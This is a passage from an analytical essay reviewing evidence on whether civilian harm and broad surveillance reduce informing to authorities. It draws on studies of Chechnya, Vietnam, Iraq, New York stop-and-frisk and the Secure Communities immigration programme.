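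If voters reward a government for preventing attacks, it may press harder on a minority community whose cooperation it also needs, and lose more information than it gains. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), argue that the executive prevents terrorism more effectively when its counterterrorism powers have some limits. A legal limit can reassure people when a promise cannot, because a government under pressure after an attack has a strong incentive to break its promises. Dragu and Polborn conclude that officials who want discretionary powers should have to show that those powers improve security as claimed. In their view, evidence that the public wants more security is not enough, since a government that sets the limits of its own power may not provide it.

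### Whether aid can make up for indiscriminate force

*Violent and Non-Violent Strategies of Counterinsurgency* (2017) uses a computer simulation to test whether a government can make up for careless violence by providing enough services to encourage civilians to help it. The simulation places 500 civilians and 100 soldiers on a grid of 2,500 squares. Each civilian has a level of anger at the government, a level of fear of it and a personal threshold for violence. Civilians become insurgents when their anger exceeds both their fear and their threshold.

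Soldiers either attack insurgents or give aid, which lowers the anger of nearby civilians. Insurgents can also attack, or they can recruit peacefully by raising civilians' anger. Two probabilities describe the quality of the soldiers' attacks: the chance that an attack removes the insurgent and the chance that it leaves any given bystander unhurt. A run ends when no insurgents remain or after 5,000 steps, which the researchers treat roughly as a lasting insurgency. They ran the simulation 38 million times across 2.43 million combinations of settings.

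The table gives the average number of steps an insurgency lasted. Good soldiers succeed more than 60 percent of the time at both removing insurgents and sparing each bystander, middling ones 40 to 60 percent of the time, and poor ones at most 30 percent. Where a side uses aid or peaceful recruitment, it does so half the time.

| Aid and peaceful recruitment | Good soldiers | Middling soldiers | Poor soldiers |
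|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses them | 15 | 106 | 4,231 |
| Both sides use them well | 145 | 1,117 | 4,689 |
| Soldiers use them well, insurgents badly | 19 | 79 | 3,234 |

The quality of the soldiers' attacks made far more difference than aid did. Soldiers who attacked poorly usually faced very long insurgencies even when they gave good aid. The bottom row of the table shows the one partial exception, which the researchers thought unrealistic because insurgents who recruited that badly would do better to stop recruiting and let the soldiers make enemies. Giving aid also takes up time that soldiers could spend chasing insurgents. The researchers acknowledge that stopping every run at 5,000 steps hides some of the differences among the worst cases.

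Much of this follows from how the simulation treats anger. When soldiers attack without provocation, each injured civilian's fear rises by a tenth of the remaining distance to its maximum, however many others are hurt, but his anger rises by a tenth of its remaining distance for every person injured. Take a civilian with average levels of anger (0.25), fear (0.5) and threshold (0.5). If he is the only person hurt, his anger rises to 0.325 and his fear to 0.55, so he stays peaceful. If five people are hurt, his anger rises to 0.625 and he becomes an insurgent. About ten civilians live within range of a typical attack, so soldiers who hurt most bystanders create insurgents faster than they remove them. If fear also grew with the number of people hurt, indiscriminate force might deter more people than it angered.

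The simulation models a different kind of backlash from the one in Berman and colleagues' game. Its civilians can become insurgents, but they never give or withhold tips. The soldiers' ability to find insurgents is fixed, so angering civilians doesn't reduce it. The simulation therefore probably understates how much indiscriminate force harms a government that relies on informants.

### How large a fall in tips would cancel the gain

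None of these models directly compares tips with broad monitoring. In Berman and colleagues' game, the government achieves nothing without information from the community, and Dragu's has no informants. In an invented example, tips identify 40 of the 100 hostile people in a city. Broad monitoring would identify 15 others, for a total of 55, if it had no effect on tips. If monitoring reduces the number of people identified through tips by a share x, the total becomes 40 × (1 − x) + 15. This equals the original 40 when x is 15/40, or 37.5 percent. If the reduction is larger, the authority finds fewer hostile people than it did before monitoring.

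The break-even point depends heavily on how many people the authority identifies from tips to begin with. If tips identify only ten of the 100, as might happen with sleepers, the authority finds more people with monitoring even if every informant stops reporting. If tips identify 80 and monitoring finds the same 15 others, a drop of about 19 percent in identifications from tips cancels the gain.

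The break-even point is lower if monitoring and tips identify some of the same people. Suppose that five of the 15 people found by monitoring are among the 40 whom tips would have identified anyway. Monitoring then adds ten people, so the authority breaks even if it loses 10 of the 35 whom only tips would identify, or about 29 percent. Monitoring may also make residents feel safe enough to talk, as Galula hoped, in which case x is negative and the authority gains tips as well as the people found by monitoring. The example leaves out deterrence, the work of following up false positives and the harm done to the people flagged.

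Measuring x requires counts of useful tips before and after a change in monitoring, and a similar place without the change for comparison. Shaver and Shapiro study harm to civilians and informing together, so their work is a natural place to look for such counts. Berman and colleagues tested their theory on 168,730 attacks in Iraq and on spending on local services, so they had to use a fall in attacks as a proxy for information sharing. This is a poor substitute because attacks can fall for other reasons. In an example that reviewers in Militaire Spectator repeat from the later book, violence fell in Kamdesh, a district of Afghanistan, between 2010 and 2012, mainly because international forces had almost entirely withdrawn and left the Taliban with nobody to fight.

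Even a direct count of calls can mislead. If monitoring deters attacks, residents have less to report, so tips can fall even when people are just as willing to give them. Researchers would need to compare tips with the number of incidents that residents could have reported. For ordinary crime, they can survey victims about whether they told the police. The authority may also have lost very little if most of the missing calls would have come from people pursuing grudges.

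## Evidence from wars: attacks and tips after civilians are harmed

Armies usually keep their records of tips secret, so most researchers who study how civilians react to harm have counted rebel attacks instead. These researchers cannot simply compare villages that soldiers struck with villages they left alone, because soldiers tend to strike where rebels are already active. Rebels' own accounts are no more reliable, because interviewers may hear from a man who took up arms after soldiers burned his house but not from a neighbour who thought about joining and stayed at home.

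A rise in the number of insurgent groups after violence against civilians is not necessarily a sign of backlash. During the Second World War, German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo, and the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, cites a history of the region that attributes the rise to existing bands splitting up because German violence made it too dangerous to gather in large groups.

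Several researchers have tried to avoid these problems with natural experiments, in which rules, timing or place determine more or less at random who is harmed.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

Lyall, a political scientist, studied the war that Russia began against insurgents in Chechnya in 1999. He recorded 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes came from two bases whose guns could reach 147 settlements. The guns hit 73 of these and never hit the other 74.

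Lyall argues that chance largely decided which villages the guns hit. The base at Shali, which accounted for 71 percent of the shelling, followed a Russian doctrine of "disturbing fire". Its gunners fired at random intervals on random days, without any sign of enemy movement, so that insurgents never knew when it was safe to travel. At the other base, Khankala, he blames accidents and drink. He cites prosecutions of soldiers and complaints from villagers, and one Russian commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay". Lyall also tested whether eight features of a village, such as its population, poverty and altitude, could predict a strike. Altitude was the best predictor, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

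The gunners might still have known which villages sheltered fighters, so for each strike Lyall paired the shelled village with a similar one that had not yet been shelled. He matched them on the eight features and on the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. In a sweep, soldiers blockade a village and check everyone's identity. For example, shells hit Sharo-Argun, a poor village of 540 people, on 5 June 2005 and killed one resident. Lyall compared it with Guni, a poor village of 710 people. There had been no attacks or sweeps in either village in the previous three months.

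| Villages | Average attacks in the 90 days before | Average attacks in the 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Matched but not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |
| Neighbours of shelled villages | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Neighbours of matched villages | 1.72 | 1.62 |

Insurgent violence was falling across Chechnya anyway, so Lyall subtracted the small fall in the matched villages from the larger fall in the shelled ones. That leaves a drop of 0.51 attacks per village, or 24 percent of the earlier level. He estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 136, and that these attacks would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. The shelling killed at least 265 people, nearly four for every soldier or militiaman it saved by his estimate. Lyall calls such force morally abhorrent and a war crime. He adds that Russia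 made no attempt to win residents over, so his comparison can't show whether doing so would have reduced attacks more.

Lyall suggests two reasons why shelling might suppress an insurgency. It can disrupt the rebels' supplies and movements, and it can turn residents against rebels who endanger them and cannot protect them. Only the second has much to do with cooperation. There are signs that disruption mattered in Chechnya, where unexploded shells made the woods so dangerous that aid organisations had to ship firewood to four heavily forested districts. Insurgents who can't cross a forest will mount fewer attacks, whatever the villagers think of them. Attacks would also fall if young men fled or residents were terrified. Lyall had no data on recruitment or fighters' movements, so he could not separate these explanations. Part of the 24 percent fall in attacks could therefore have come from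 villages that hated the garrison and told it nothing.

The matched villages were also within range of the same guns. If news of a shelling angered people all over Chechnya, attacks would have risen in both groups, and the difference between them would not have shown that rise. The study therefore measures the effect of shelling on a village that was hit, when any village nearby could have been hit, but not what would have happened without any shelling.

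### Revenge that comes later or elsewhere

Souleimanov and Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?* (2016), object that Lyall looked for a reaction too soon and, in some cases, in the wrong place. Their ethnographic evidence comes from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005. They distinguish random force from retributive force, which punishes a village for rebels' actions. After retributive force, villagers who wanted revenge waited at least nine months. They attacked in other areas because an attack near home could bring more punishment on their families. After random force, they had less reason to fear such punishment, so they attacked in the same area, but they still waited at least six months.

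If this is right, a 90-day window misses both kinds of revenge. Lyall had already checked settlements within five kilometres of each shelled village and found no sign that attacks had moved there. He also found that a first attack after a shelling was most likely within two weeks, and that shelled villages were about 30 percent less likely than matched ones to see a first attack at any given time. Neither test fully answers the objection, because avengers can travel further than five kilometres and the time to a first attack doesn't show whether a second wave came half a year later.

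However, ethnographic accounts can show that delayed revenge happened, but not how much. Lyall's conclusion would hold if shelling prevented 81 attacks within three months and provoked 20 later, but not if it provoked 200. Tracking attacks for longer would be of limited help, because the average shelled village was struck about twice, and after a year its attack count would also reflect sweeps, arrests and other events there.

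### A rounding rule in Vietnam

American bombing in Vietnam provided a cleaner natural experiment, with the opposite result. Dell and Querubin (2017) found in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that a computer had helped decide which places the US Air Force bombed. It combined the answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the economy into a score for each hamlet from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "very insecure" (VoxEU, *Nation building through foreign intervention*). The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, and planners used the rounded score as one of several factors in allocating the week's bombing missions.

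A hamlet with a score of 2.49 therefore appeared as a 2, and one with 2.51 as a 3, although they hardly differed. Planes were significantly more likely to bomb the one rounded down. Dell and Querubin could estimate the bombing's effects by comparing hamlets just below a cut-off with hamlets just above it.

Rounding changed a hamlet's chance of being bombed but did not determine whether it was bombed, so the estimate had to allow for that. As an invented example, suppose that planes bomb 30 percent of hamlets just below a cut-off and 20 percent of those just above it. Later, 41 percent of the lower group and 38 percent of the upper group have a guerrilla squad. If rounding affected the hamlets only through bombing, an extra 10 percentage points of bombing produced an extra 3 points of squads. Dividing 3 by 0.10 shows that bombing a hamlet raises its chance of having a squad by about 30 percentage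 points.

This calculation fails if anyone used the printed score for another purpose, such as deciding where to send troops. Dell and Querubin found no evidence of that. The hamlets on either side of the cut-offs were alike before the computer scored them. In a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them, the cut-offs made no difference.

The table gives their estimates of what happened when a place went from no bombing to the average amount.

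| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The village has a Vietcong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Vietcong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist civic organisations | −13 |

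These effects are large, given that on average only 38 percent of villages had a guerrilla squad. The squads were part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase can't just reflect rebel units moving in from elsewhere. Few residents moved away, and the limited effects that Dell and Querubin found on nearby places mostly went in the same direction as those on the bombed ones, so flight and displacement are much less of a concern than in Chechnya.

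The scoring system also created a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. A planner who looked only at the scores would have seen a hostile hamlet getting worse and concluded that the bombing was justified.

The design measures the effect of bombing only on hamlets where rounding tipped the decision, which may differ from the effect on a Vietcong stronghold that planes would have bombed whatever its score. The civic results are also ambiguous evidence of lost cooperation. Residents may have refused to pay tax to a government that bombed them, but tax collectors may equally have been afraid to visit. Dell and Querubin have qualitative evidence for the first reading. One soldier told an interviewer that he volunteered to fight in the south immediately after an American bomb killed his fiancée.

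Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas had already reported in 2011 that bombing in September 1969 increased Vietcong activity over the following months. According to Dell and Querubin, the 2011 study used Vietcong activity in July and August to predict the bombing, then used the predicted bombing to explain activity in the autumn. Dell and Querubin object that summer activity probably also affected autumn activity directly, for instance because the same guerrillas were still there. Their own method does not depend on earlier rebel activity, so their evidence is stronger.

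It is hard to say why the results from Vietnam and Chechnya differ so much. They cover different outcomes over different periods, so some of the disagreement may not be real. But the rebels' prospects also differed. Many Vietnamese saw the Vietcong as heirs to the struggle against French rule, while the Chechen insurgents fell from an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate force helps rebels only when they can shelter the people it drives to them. If he is right, such force should have backfired more in Vietnam than in Chechnya.

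### Whether extreme force works

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, tries to explain such differences by the amount of force a government uses. He assumes that residents mostly want to stay alive and will support whichever side is more dangerous to oppose. Suppose three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must then fire three times as many bullets to do equal damage. If it fires fewer, residents are safer with the rebels, and the rebels grow. If it fires more, the rebels eventually lose supporters faster than they can replace them, and their campaign collapses. In Zhukov's theory, moderate repression therefore increases rebel attacks and extreme repression reduces them, even though the government kills more innocent people than the rebels do.

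His basic model, like the computer simulation of soldiers and insurgents, holds the quality of the government's information fixed in the short run, so a government in the model loses no tips when it harms residents.

Zhukov tested the theory using 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, collected by the Russian human rights group Memorial. He counted both by district and month, then measured how many rebel attacks followed government violence the next month. To make quiet and violent districts more comparable, he gave less weight to government actions that were typical of a district's circumstances. He also adjusted for lasting differences between districts.

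He fitted the data in two ways. A smooth curve predicts fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and fewer than one again after a month with 250. The second method, which allows a sudden break, predicts 26 attacks after a month with 100 operations and a drop from 297 attacks to under 20 when operations exceed 187.

The figure of 297 is a reason for caution, because no district in the data ever had more than 64 rebel attacks in a month. The downward part of both curves is based on few cases, since the average district saw only 17 government operations a month. A quiet month may also follow an exceptionally violent one because a big offensive ended, or because the rebels left before it began. Zhukov's adjustments account for these possibilities only as far as his data record them.

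Zhukov then repeated the analysis on 71 countries, using four international collections of conflict reports. Depending on the collection, attacks rose and then fell as repression increased in 60 to 94 percent of countries when he used the smooth curve, and in 65 to 96 percent when he used the sudden break. He acknowledges that these models do less to remove other differences between places than his Chechen ones. The simple formula behind the smooth curve can also make it bend downwards when attacks only level off. The models with a break provide some protection against this, and it is reassuring that their results are mostly similar.

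With the smooth curves, the turning point beyond which more repression reduced attacks was typically around ten standard deviations above a country's average monthly level of repression. In a few countries, Zhukov found no turning point, and repression only increased attacks. He concludes that repression often looks counterproductive because governments seldom use enough of it.

This makes the theory difficult to refute. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, and the bombing still strengthened the Vietcong. Zhukov could reply that outside support had raised the threshold even higher than that, although his evidence for this effect is weak. He also says that neither side can know the threshold in advance. A government that tries to reach it will therefore strengthen its enemies for an unknown length of time, and may never succeed.

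It is also unclear how Zhukov's results fit with Lyall's. Two artillery strikes on a village over five and a half years seem like a moderate amount of force, yet Lyall found fewer attacks afterwards. Attacks may have moved from shelled villages to other parts of the same district. Lyall's village counts would then fall while Zhukov's district counts rose. Lyall's check on nearby settlements is evidence against this, but it only covers those within five kilometres.

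On the Chechen curve, repression "works" where a single district endures at least six government operations a day, including shelling, air strikes, assassinations, sweeps and arrests. Lyall cites estimates that between 15,000 and 25,000 civilians had died in the war since 1999 and about 5,000 people had disappeared. The harm continues after the fighting ends. Zhukov finds that governments emerging from civil wars tend to have more secret police agencies, less free speech and tighter limits on foreign travel, and that the number of agencies starts to decline only after about 40 years.

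### Tips in Iraq

None of this shows whether harmed civilians stop informing. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, looked at this directly, using declassified records of the tips that Iraqis gave to American-led and Iraqi forces. Tips came by email, in person, and through a national telephone hotline and dozens of local ones. The records, which they had to read off charts in military briefings, cover 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces week by week from June 2007 into the summer of 2008.

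The count included only tips that officials judged useful, which matters because insurgents tried to jam the tip lines. According to one military document, three out of four calls were harassment or death threats. In Basra, false calls outnumbered genuine ones by between 10 to 1 and 240 to 1, depending on the day.

For deaths, they used press reports compiled by the organisation Iraq Body Count. They separated civilians whom coalition forces killed during combat from civilians whom insurgents killed while attacking coalition or government targets. They left out deliberate sectarian murders, except as a control. In a firefight, luck plays a large part in whether a bullet hits a bystander, so sudden changes in these deaths should be close to random once other trends are removed. In simplified form, their model is:

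change in tips this week = b × (change in coalition-caused deaths last week) + c × (change in insurgent-caused deaths last week) + controls

Analyzing changes over time removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces. The controls account for the amount of fighting, sectarian killings and anything that affected the whole country in a given week.

In the preferred version, b is −0.77 and c is 0.47. Each additional civilian death caused by the coalition was followed by about 0.8 fewer useful tips in that province the next week, and each one caused by insurgents was followed by about 0.5 more. The opposite signs rule out the explanation that people called less because they were staying indoors and seeing less, since tips would then have fallen after deaths caused by either side.

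Shaver and Shapiro expected the loss of tips after coalition-caused deaths to be larger than the gain after insurgent-caused ones. A resident angry with the coalition only had to stay silent, but one angry with the insurgents had to risk his life to inform on them. Insurgents sometimes checked the call records on people's phones at roadblocks, and they were likely to torture and kill anyone they caught informing. The estimated loss (0.8) was larger than the estimated gain (0.5), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

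The main result held up when they dropped any one province, removed extreme weeks, or controlled for several weeks of earlier fighting and tips. They also tested whether this week's change in tips was related to next week's deaths, which it should not be, and in 11 of 12 tests it was not. The rise in tips after insurgent-caused deaths is less certain than the rest of the result, because it stops being statistically significant when the model also includes fighting and deaths in the current week.

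The median province received 24 useful tips a week, so losing 0.77 tips after a coalition-caused death was a drop of about 3 percent. The mean was 212, because a few provinces received far more. (Shaver and Shapiro describe two extra tips as roughly 10 percent of the weekly mean, but that is close to right only for the median.) According to the data, coalition forces killed about 1,300 civilians in combat across the whole period. At 0.77 tips per death, that comes to roughly 1,000 lost tips, which is under 1 percent of the approximately 165,000 useful tips Iraqis supplied in that time.

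In the hypothetical city, tips identified 40 hostile people and broad monitoring would find another 15, so a 37.5 percent fall in tips would cancel the gain from monitoring. The average falls in Iraq were far smaller. In a median province, a fall that large would take about a dozen coalition-caused deaths in one week, if each death had the same effect.

The true loss may have been larger. The model compares one week with the next and assumes that tips recover once the killing stops, so it would understate the effect if some people stopped calling for good. It also averages over provinces with a median population of about a million. People on the street where soldiers shot someone might have stopped calling while the rest of the province called as usual, and the insurgents may have been on that street. Nor can the model measure how much Iraqis had already stopped reporting before June 2007,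 after four years of war. Shaver and Shapiro (2021) reported both effects in the same directions in the published version of their study.

### What one more tip achieved

Wright, Condra and colleagues found a similar response in Afghanistan. Their paper, *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, uses declassified military records and reports that civilians gave security forces more information after insurgents harmed them. This supports the less certain half of the Iraqi result, but because it concerns harm by insurgents, it does not show whether government forces lose tips when they harm civilians.

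A small change in the number of tips could still matter if each one is valuable. *Lessons From the Long War* (Griffiths 2019), a review of the later book by Berman, Felter and Shapiro, repeats an estimate that each additional tip in Basra, Iraq, in 2006 reduced mortar attacks by 50 percent and roadside bombs by 15 percent. The mortar figure can't hold for many tips, since five would then eliminate 97 percent of mortar attacks. It is more plausible if tips were scarce and a few mortar crews did most of the firing. Some of the apparent effect may also come from whatever made people willing to call, such as more soldiers on the streets.

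Other evidence suggests that tips were valuable. One American counterintelligence unit in Iraq reported that tips accounted for 80 percent of its information from human sources and all of its operations. In Afghanistan, the Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night, reportedly to stop villagers from calling in tips. Shaver and Shapiro also cite research linking better mobile phone coverage in Iraq to less insurgent violence, which the researchers attributed to phones making it safer to inform.

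Griffiths, an army officer, concludes that soldiers need the cooperation of a few well-placed people more than they need general popularity. This fits the Iraqi figures, in which hundreds of tips a week kept coming despite the deaths. His conclusion is less reassuring when only one or two people know of a plot.

### Watching without killing

Broad monitoring usually kills nobody. The closest thing to it in Chechnya was the sweep, in which soldiers checked the identities of a whole village. Lyall matched villages on earlier sweeps to keep them from distorting his estimate of the effect of shelling, so that estimate does not measure the effect of sweeps. Even in a study of sweeps, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the identity checks, because soldiers often also robbed, abducted or killed people. Zhukov counts an arrest and an air strike each as one incident of government violence.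 Shaver and Shapiro's data leave out house searches that killed nobody, even if they embittered a whole street.

Zhukov makes one comparison that involves surveillance. Governments with many secret police agencies at the start of a conflict reached the turning point at about 6 standard deviations above their average level of repression, compared with 11 or 12 for governments with fewer. He suggests that a government that knows more about its opponents can target them more precisely, so it needs less violence. However, the number of agencies is a crude measure of surveillance, because secret police recruit informers, arrest people and kill them as well as tapping phones. The comparison therefore cannot show whether surveillance adds to informing or replaces it.

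Dell and Querubin compared two neighboring regions of South Vietnam, one commanded by the US Marines and the other by the US Army. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids, while the Marines placed small units inside villages to work with local security forces, and also built schools and provided medical care. Near the boundary, hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer Vietcong attacks and were less likely to have a Vietcong presence. Residents of the Marines' region also had a better opinion of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Vietcong attacks had been about equally common on both sides beforehand.

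Soldiers who live in a village see much more of its daily life than soldiers who raid it and leave. The comparison therefore suggests that close observation need not alienate people when the observers also protect them and limit the use of firepower. But the clinics or the absence of shelling may explain the result, and Dell and Querubin could not separate these from other differences between the two services. Isolating the effect of observation would require places where the authorities stopped and searched many people but rarely killed them, which is more common in policing than in war.

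## Evidence from policing: stops, immigration checks and crime reports

New York in the 2000s comes close to that. Between 2006 and 2011, its police stopped pedestrians about 547,000 times a year, roughly 10,000 stops for every shooting that involved an officer. *Stopped by the Police* (Tebes and Fagan, 2022), a preliminary paper, estimates that in the highest-crime neighbourhoods, officers made 7.5 stops a year for every Black male resident aged 14 to 18.

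American law requires an officer to have reasonable suspicion of the person he stops, so these stops were not quite broad monitoring. But the suspicion could be very weak. Officers ticked their reasons on a list that included "furtive movements" and "suspicious bulge", and about 86 percent of stops uncovered no wrongdoing. For a teenager in one of these neighbourhoods, the stops were probably little different from broad monitoring.

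### Officers and stops in New York

New York's police often increased patrols and stops together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected crime. Under Operation Impact, which began in 2003, commanders nominated small areas with a lot of crime, known as impact zones. The department sent about 1,500 officers fresh from the police academy to these zones and encouraged them to stop people and enforce laws against minor offences.

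*The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests* (MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, 2016) compared the zones with other areas in the same police precincts, month by month, from 2004 to 2012. Reported crime was 12 percent lower in the zones, and burglary 46 percent lower. Crime was also 7 percent lower in the areas next to the zones. Robberies there were about 5 percent higher, though, so some robbers may have moved a few streets away.

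The 12 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from comparing areas within a precinct in the same month, without adjusting for each area's usual level of crime. When the researchers added that adjustment, along with a smooth trend for each precinct, the fall in total crime became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant, though robbery, assault and burglary still fell. They prefer the original version because areas in the same precinct became zones together, and the second version wrongly treats them as independent. But that problem mainly affects the second version's margins of error, and doesn't explain why its estimate is smaller.

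MacDonald and colleagues then sorted the stops by the reasons officers had ticked. They classed a stop as "probable cause" if the officer had seen signs of a drug deal or a violent crime, or had seen someone "casing" a victim or a building. They classed it as "general suspicion" if the officer had ticked only reasons such as furtive movements, a bulge or a match with a description. After an area became a zone, extra probable-cause stops were associated with fewer crimes, but the effect was tiny. The average area inside a zone had about five crimes and four probable-cause stops a month, and they estimated that those four stops prevented about a fifth of one crime. General-suspicion stops were 50 percent more common and had no consistent relationship with crime.

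Tebes and Fagan studied what happened when New York City police largely gave up stops. A federal lawsuit, Floyd v. City of New York, ended in a ruling that the department's practices were unconstitutional, and from 2012 the number of stops fell permanently by about 95 percent. Tebes and Fagan compared neighbourhoods where the police had made more stops than the local crime rate would predict with neighbourhoods where the police had made fewer. Stop rates fell twice as far in the first group, but over the next five years that group saw no relative increase in shootings, killings or serious crime overall. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 1.5 percent in felonies and violent misdemeanours.

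Tebes and Fagan also re-examined the impact zones. In a new zone, stops and the number of officers making them both rose by about 35 percent, and by the third year felonies and violent misdemeanours had fallen by 8 percent. The end of mass stops barely changed where officers worked. Tebes and Fagan conclude that the presence of officers, rather than the stops, deterred serious crime.

The remaining stops were far more precise. The table uses Tebes and Fagan's figures, except for the last row, which is the number of stops multiplied by the share that found a gun.

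| | 2006–2011 | 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per year | 546,745 | 19,001 |
| Stops that led to an arrest | 5.8% | 24% |
| Stops that found a gun | 0.13% | 1.9% |
| Guns found per year | about 710 | about 360 |

The police made more than half a million fewer stops a year and found about 350 fewer guns, or one fewer gun for every 1,500 fewer stops. The comparison is rough, because fewer people may have carried guns in the later period and officers may not have recorded every stop. But it is consistent with the earlier finding that officers could have frisked far fewer people and still recovered most of the weapons.

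The stops also did harm that police records would not show. Tebes and Fagan estimate that the reform kept about 660 students a year from leaving high school early, more than 90 percent of them Black or Hispanic. Their estimates for the most affected schools vary almost fivefold depending on the method, so the true number could be quite different. But driving hundreds of teenagers out of school would need a large benefit to justify it, and Tebes and Fagan could not find one.

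### Stops in other places

*Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 studies and found 13 percent less crime in areas where the police used stops than in comparison areas, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 16 percent. Nearby areas had 7 percent less, so crime does not seem to have simply moved. The review covers any programme in which stops were a main component, and many such programmes also put more officers on the street. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that stops may reduce crime merely by making the police more visible. MacDonald and colleagues found a reduction of about the same size for extra officers and extra stops together, so the review doesn't show that the stops themselves reduced crime and need not contradict the findings from New York.

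Only one of the 40 studies was a randomised trial, and 33 came from the United States. On Europe, the review cites researchers who saw no clear evidence of a meaningful reduction in crime, including Tiratelli and colleagues, who wrote about British stop-and-search.

People whom the police had stopped had 46 percent higher odds of a mental health problem than people who had not been stopped. If 20 percent of those not stopped had such a problem, about 27 percent of those stopped would. Their odds of a physical health problem were 36 percent higher, and they also admitted to more offending. Many of these studies could not establish whether the stops or the problems came first, and some of the difference must exist because officers are more likely to stop people who are already in trouble.

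The people stopped also thought worse of the police, but surveys of whole communities found no such change. Petersen and colleagues infer that the damage may be limited to people who are stopped. That is much less reassuring where the police stop the average teenage boy several times a year than in a town where they stop few people.

None of these results directly shows whether people told the police less. Most crime statistics count only what somebody reported or an officer saw. If stops made victims reluctant to call, recorded crime would fall and the programme would look successful. Stops can also inflate recorded crime. MacDonald and colleagues found that recorded weapons offences rose in the impact zones, mostly because officers who searched more people found more knives.

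The end of mass stops in New York offers an indirect test of whether such stops discourage people from giving police information. If the stops had kept many victims from reporting crimes, reports should have recovered once the stops ended, and recorded crime should have risen most where stops fell most, but it did not. A large recovery in reporting could have gone unnoticed only if crime had fallen by about as much, and the simpler explanation is that neither changed much. This result counts against the view that mass stops reduce the information police receive, but not strongly, because a comparison between neighbourhoods cannot detect a change in trust across the whole city.

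### Checking everyone who was arrested

A better test needs a count of crimes that does not depend on the police. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) uses such a count to study Secure Communities, a programme the US government launched in 2008. Local jails already sent the FBI the fingerprints of everyone they booked. Under the programme, the prints also went to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with immigration records. If it found grounds for deportation, its enforcement agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), could ask the jail to hold the person. Local officials could not opt out of sending the prints. According to Econofact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, over 400,000 people were deported through the programme between 2008 and 2014.

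The computer checked only people whom the police had arrested, so in principle victims and witnesses had nothing to fear. But in a 2012 survey, 44 percent of Latinos said they would be less likely to contact the police after a crime, for fear that officers would ask about their own immigration status or that of people they knew. The figure was 70 percent among unauthorised immigrants, and even among Latinos born in the United States it was 28 percent. The fear had some basis, because about 20 percent of the people whom jails handed over to ICE had no criminal charge or conviction.

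To find out whether victims kept quiet, Gonçalves and colleagues used the National Crime Victimization Survey. Each year, about 240,000 people say in the survey whether they have been the victim of a crime in the past six months and, if so, whether they told the police. The data therefore include crimes that were never reported to the police, along with each victim's ethnicity.

The government could not connect every county at once, so it added them in stages between October 2008 and January 2013. The order was unrelated to local crime once the make-up of the population was taken into account. The researchers compared Hispanic residents of counties that joined earlier with those in the last quarter of counties to join, after August 2011. As Lyall had done with shelled villages, they subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first. Before the programme arrived, the two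 groups had followed similar trends.

| Hispanic residents | Before the programme | Change in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes that victims reported to the police | 33% | down about 9.5 percentage points (30%) |
| Chance of being a victim in any month | 0.9% | up 0.15 percentage points (16%) |
| Chance of being a victim and reporting it | about 0.3% | no detectable change |

If the result holds for the whole country, Hispanic residents suffered about 1.3 million additional crimes in two years, mostly property crimes. Other residents reported crimes as often as before and were victims no more often on average, although crime rose for those in heavily Hispanic areas. The programme's stated purpose was to reduce crime, but the estimates rule out a fall in victimisation of more than 3.3 percent for the population as a whole.

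Earlier researchers used police records and concluded that Secure Communities had no effect on crime. Those records include only reported crimes (the last row of the table), where the rise in crime and the fall in reporting offset each other.

If crimes rose by 16 percent and victims became 30 percent less likely to report them, reported crimes should have fallen by about 19 percent, but the count did not change. The researchers estimated the three changes separately, each with its own margin of error, so the most likely explanation is that crime rose by somewhat more than 16 percent or that reporting fell by somewhat less than 30 percent. A later version, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), calculates that a 10 percent fall in reporting increases offending by 7.9 percent, compared with about 5 percent implied by the 2024 draft. Reported crimes would then fall by only about 3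 percent, which is closer to the unchanged count.

### Why less reporting can mean more crime

Gonçalves and colleagues explain the rise in crime with a simple model. An offender's expected punishment is

r × a × (x + p × D)

where r is the chance that the victim reports the crime, a is the chance that the police then catch the offender, x is the ordinary punishment, p is the chance that a caught offender is referred to immigration officials, and D is the cost of deportation to him. Secure Communities raised p. But a victim also weighs the benefit of reporting against the trouble it causes, and part of that trouble is the risk, real or imagined, of deportation. So a rise in p also lowers r.

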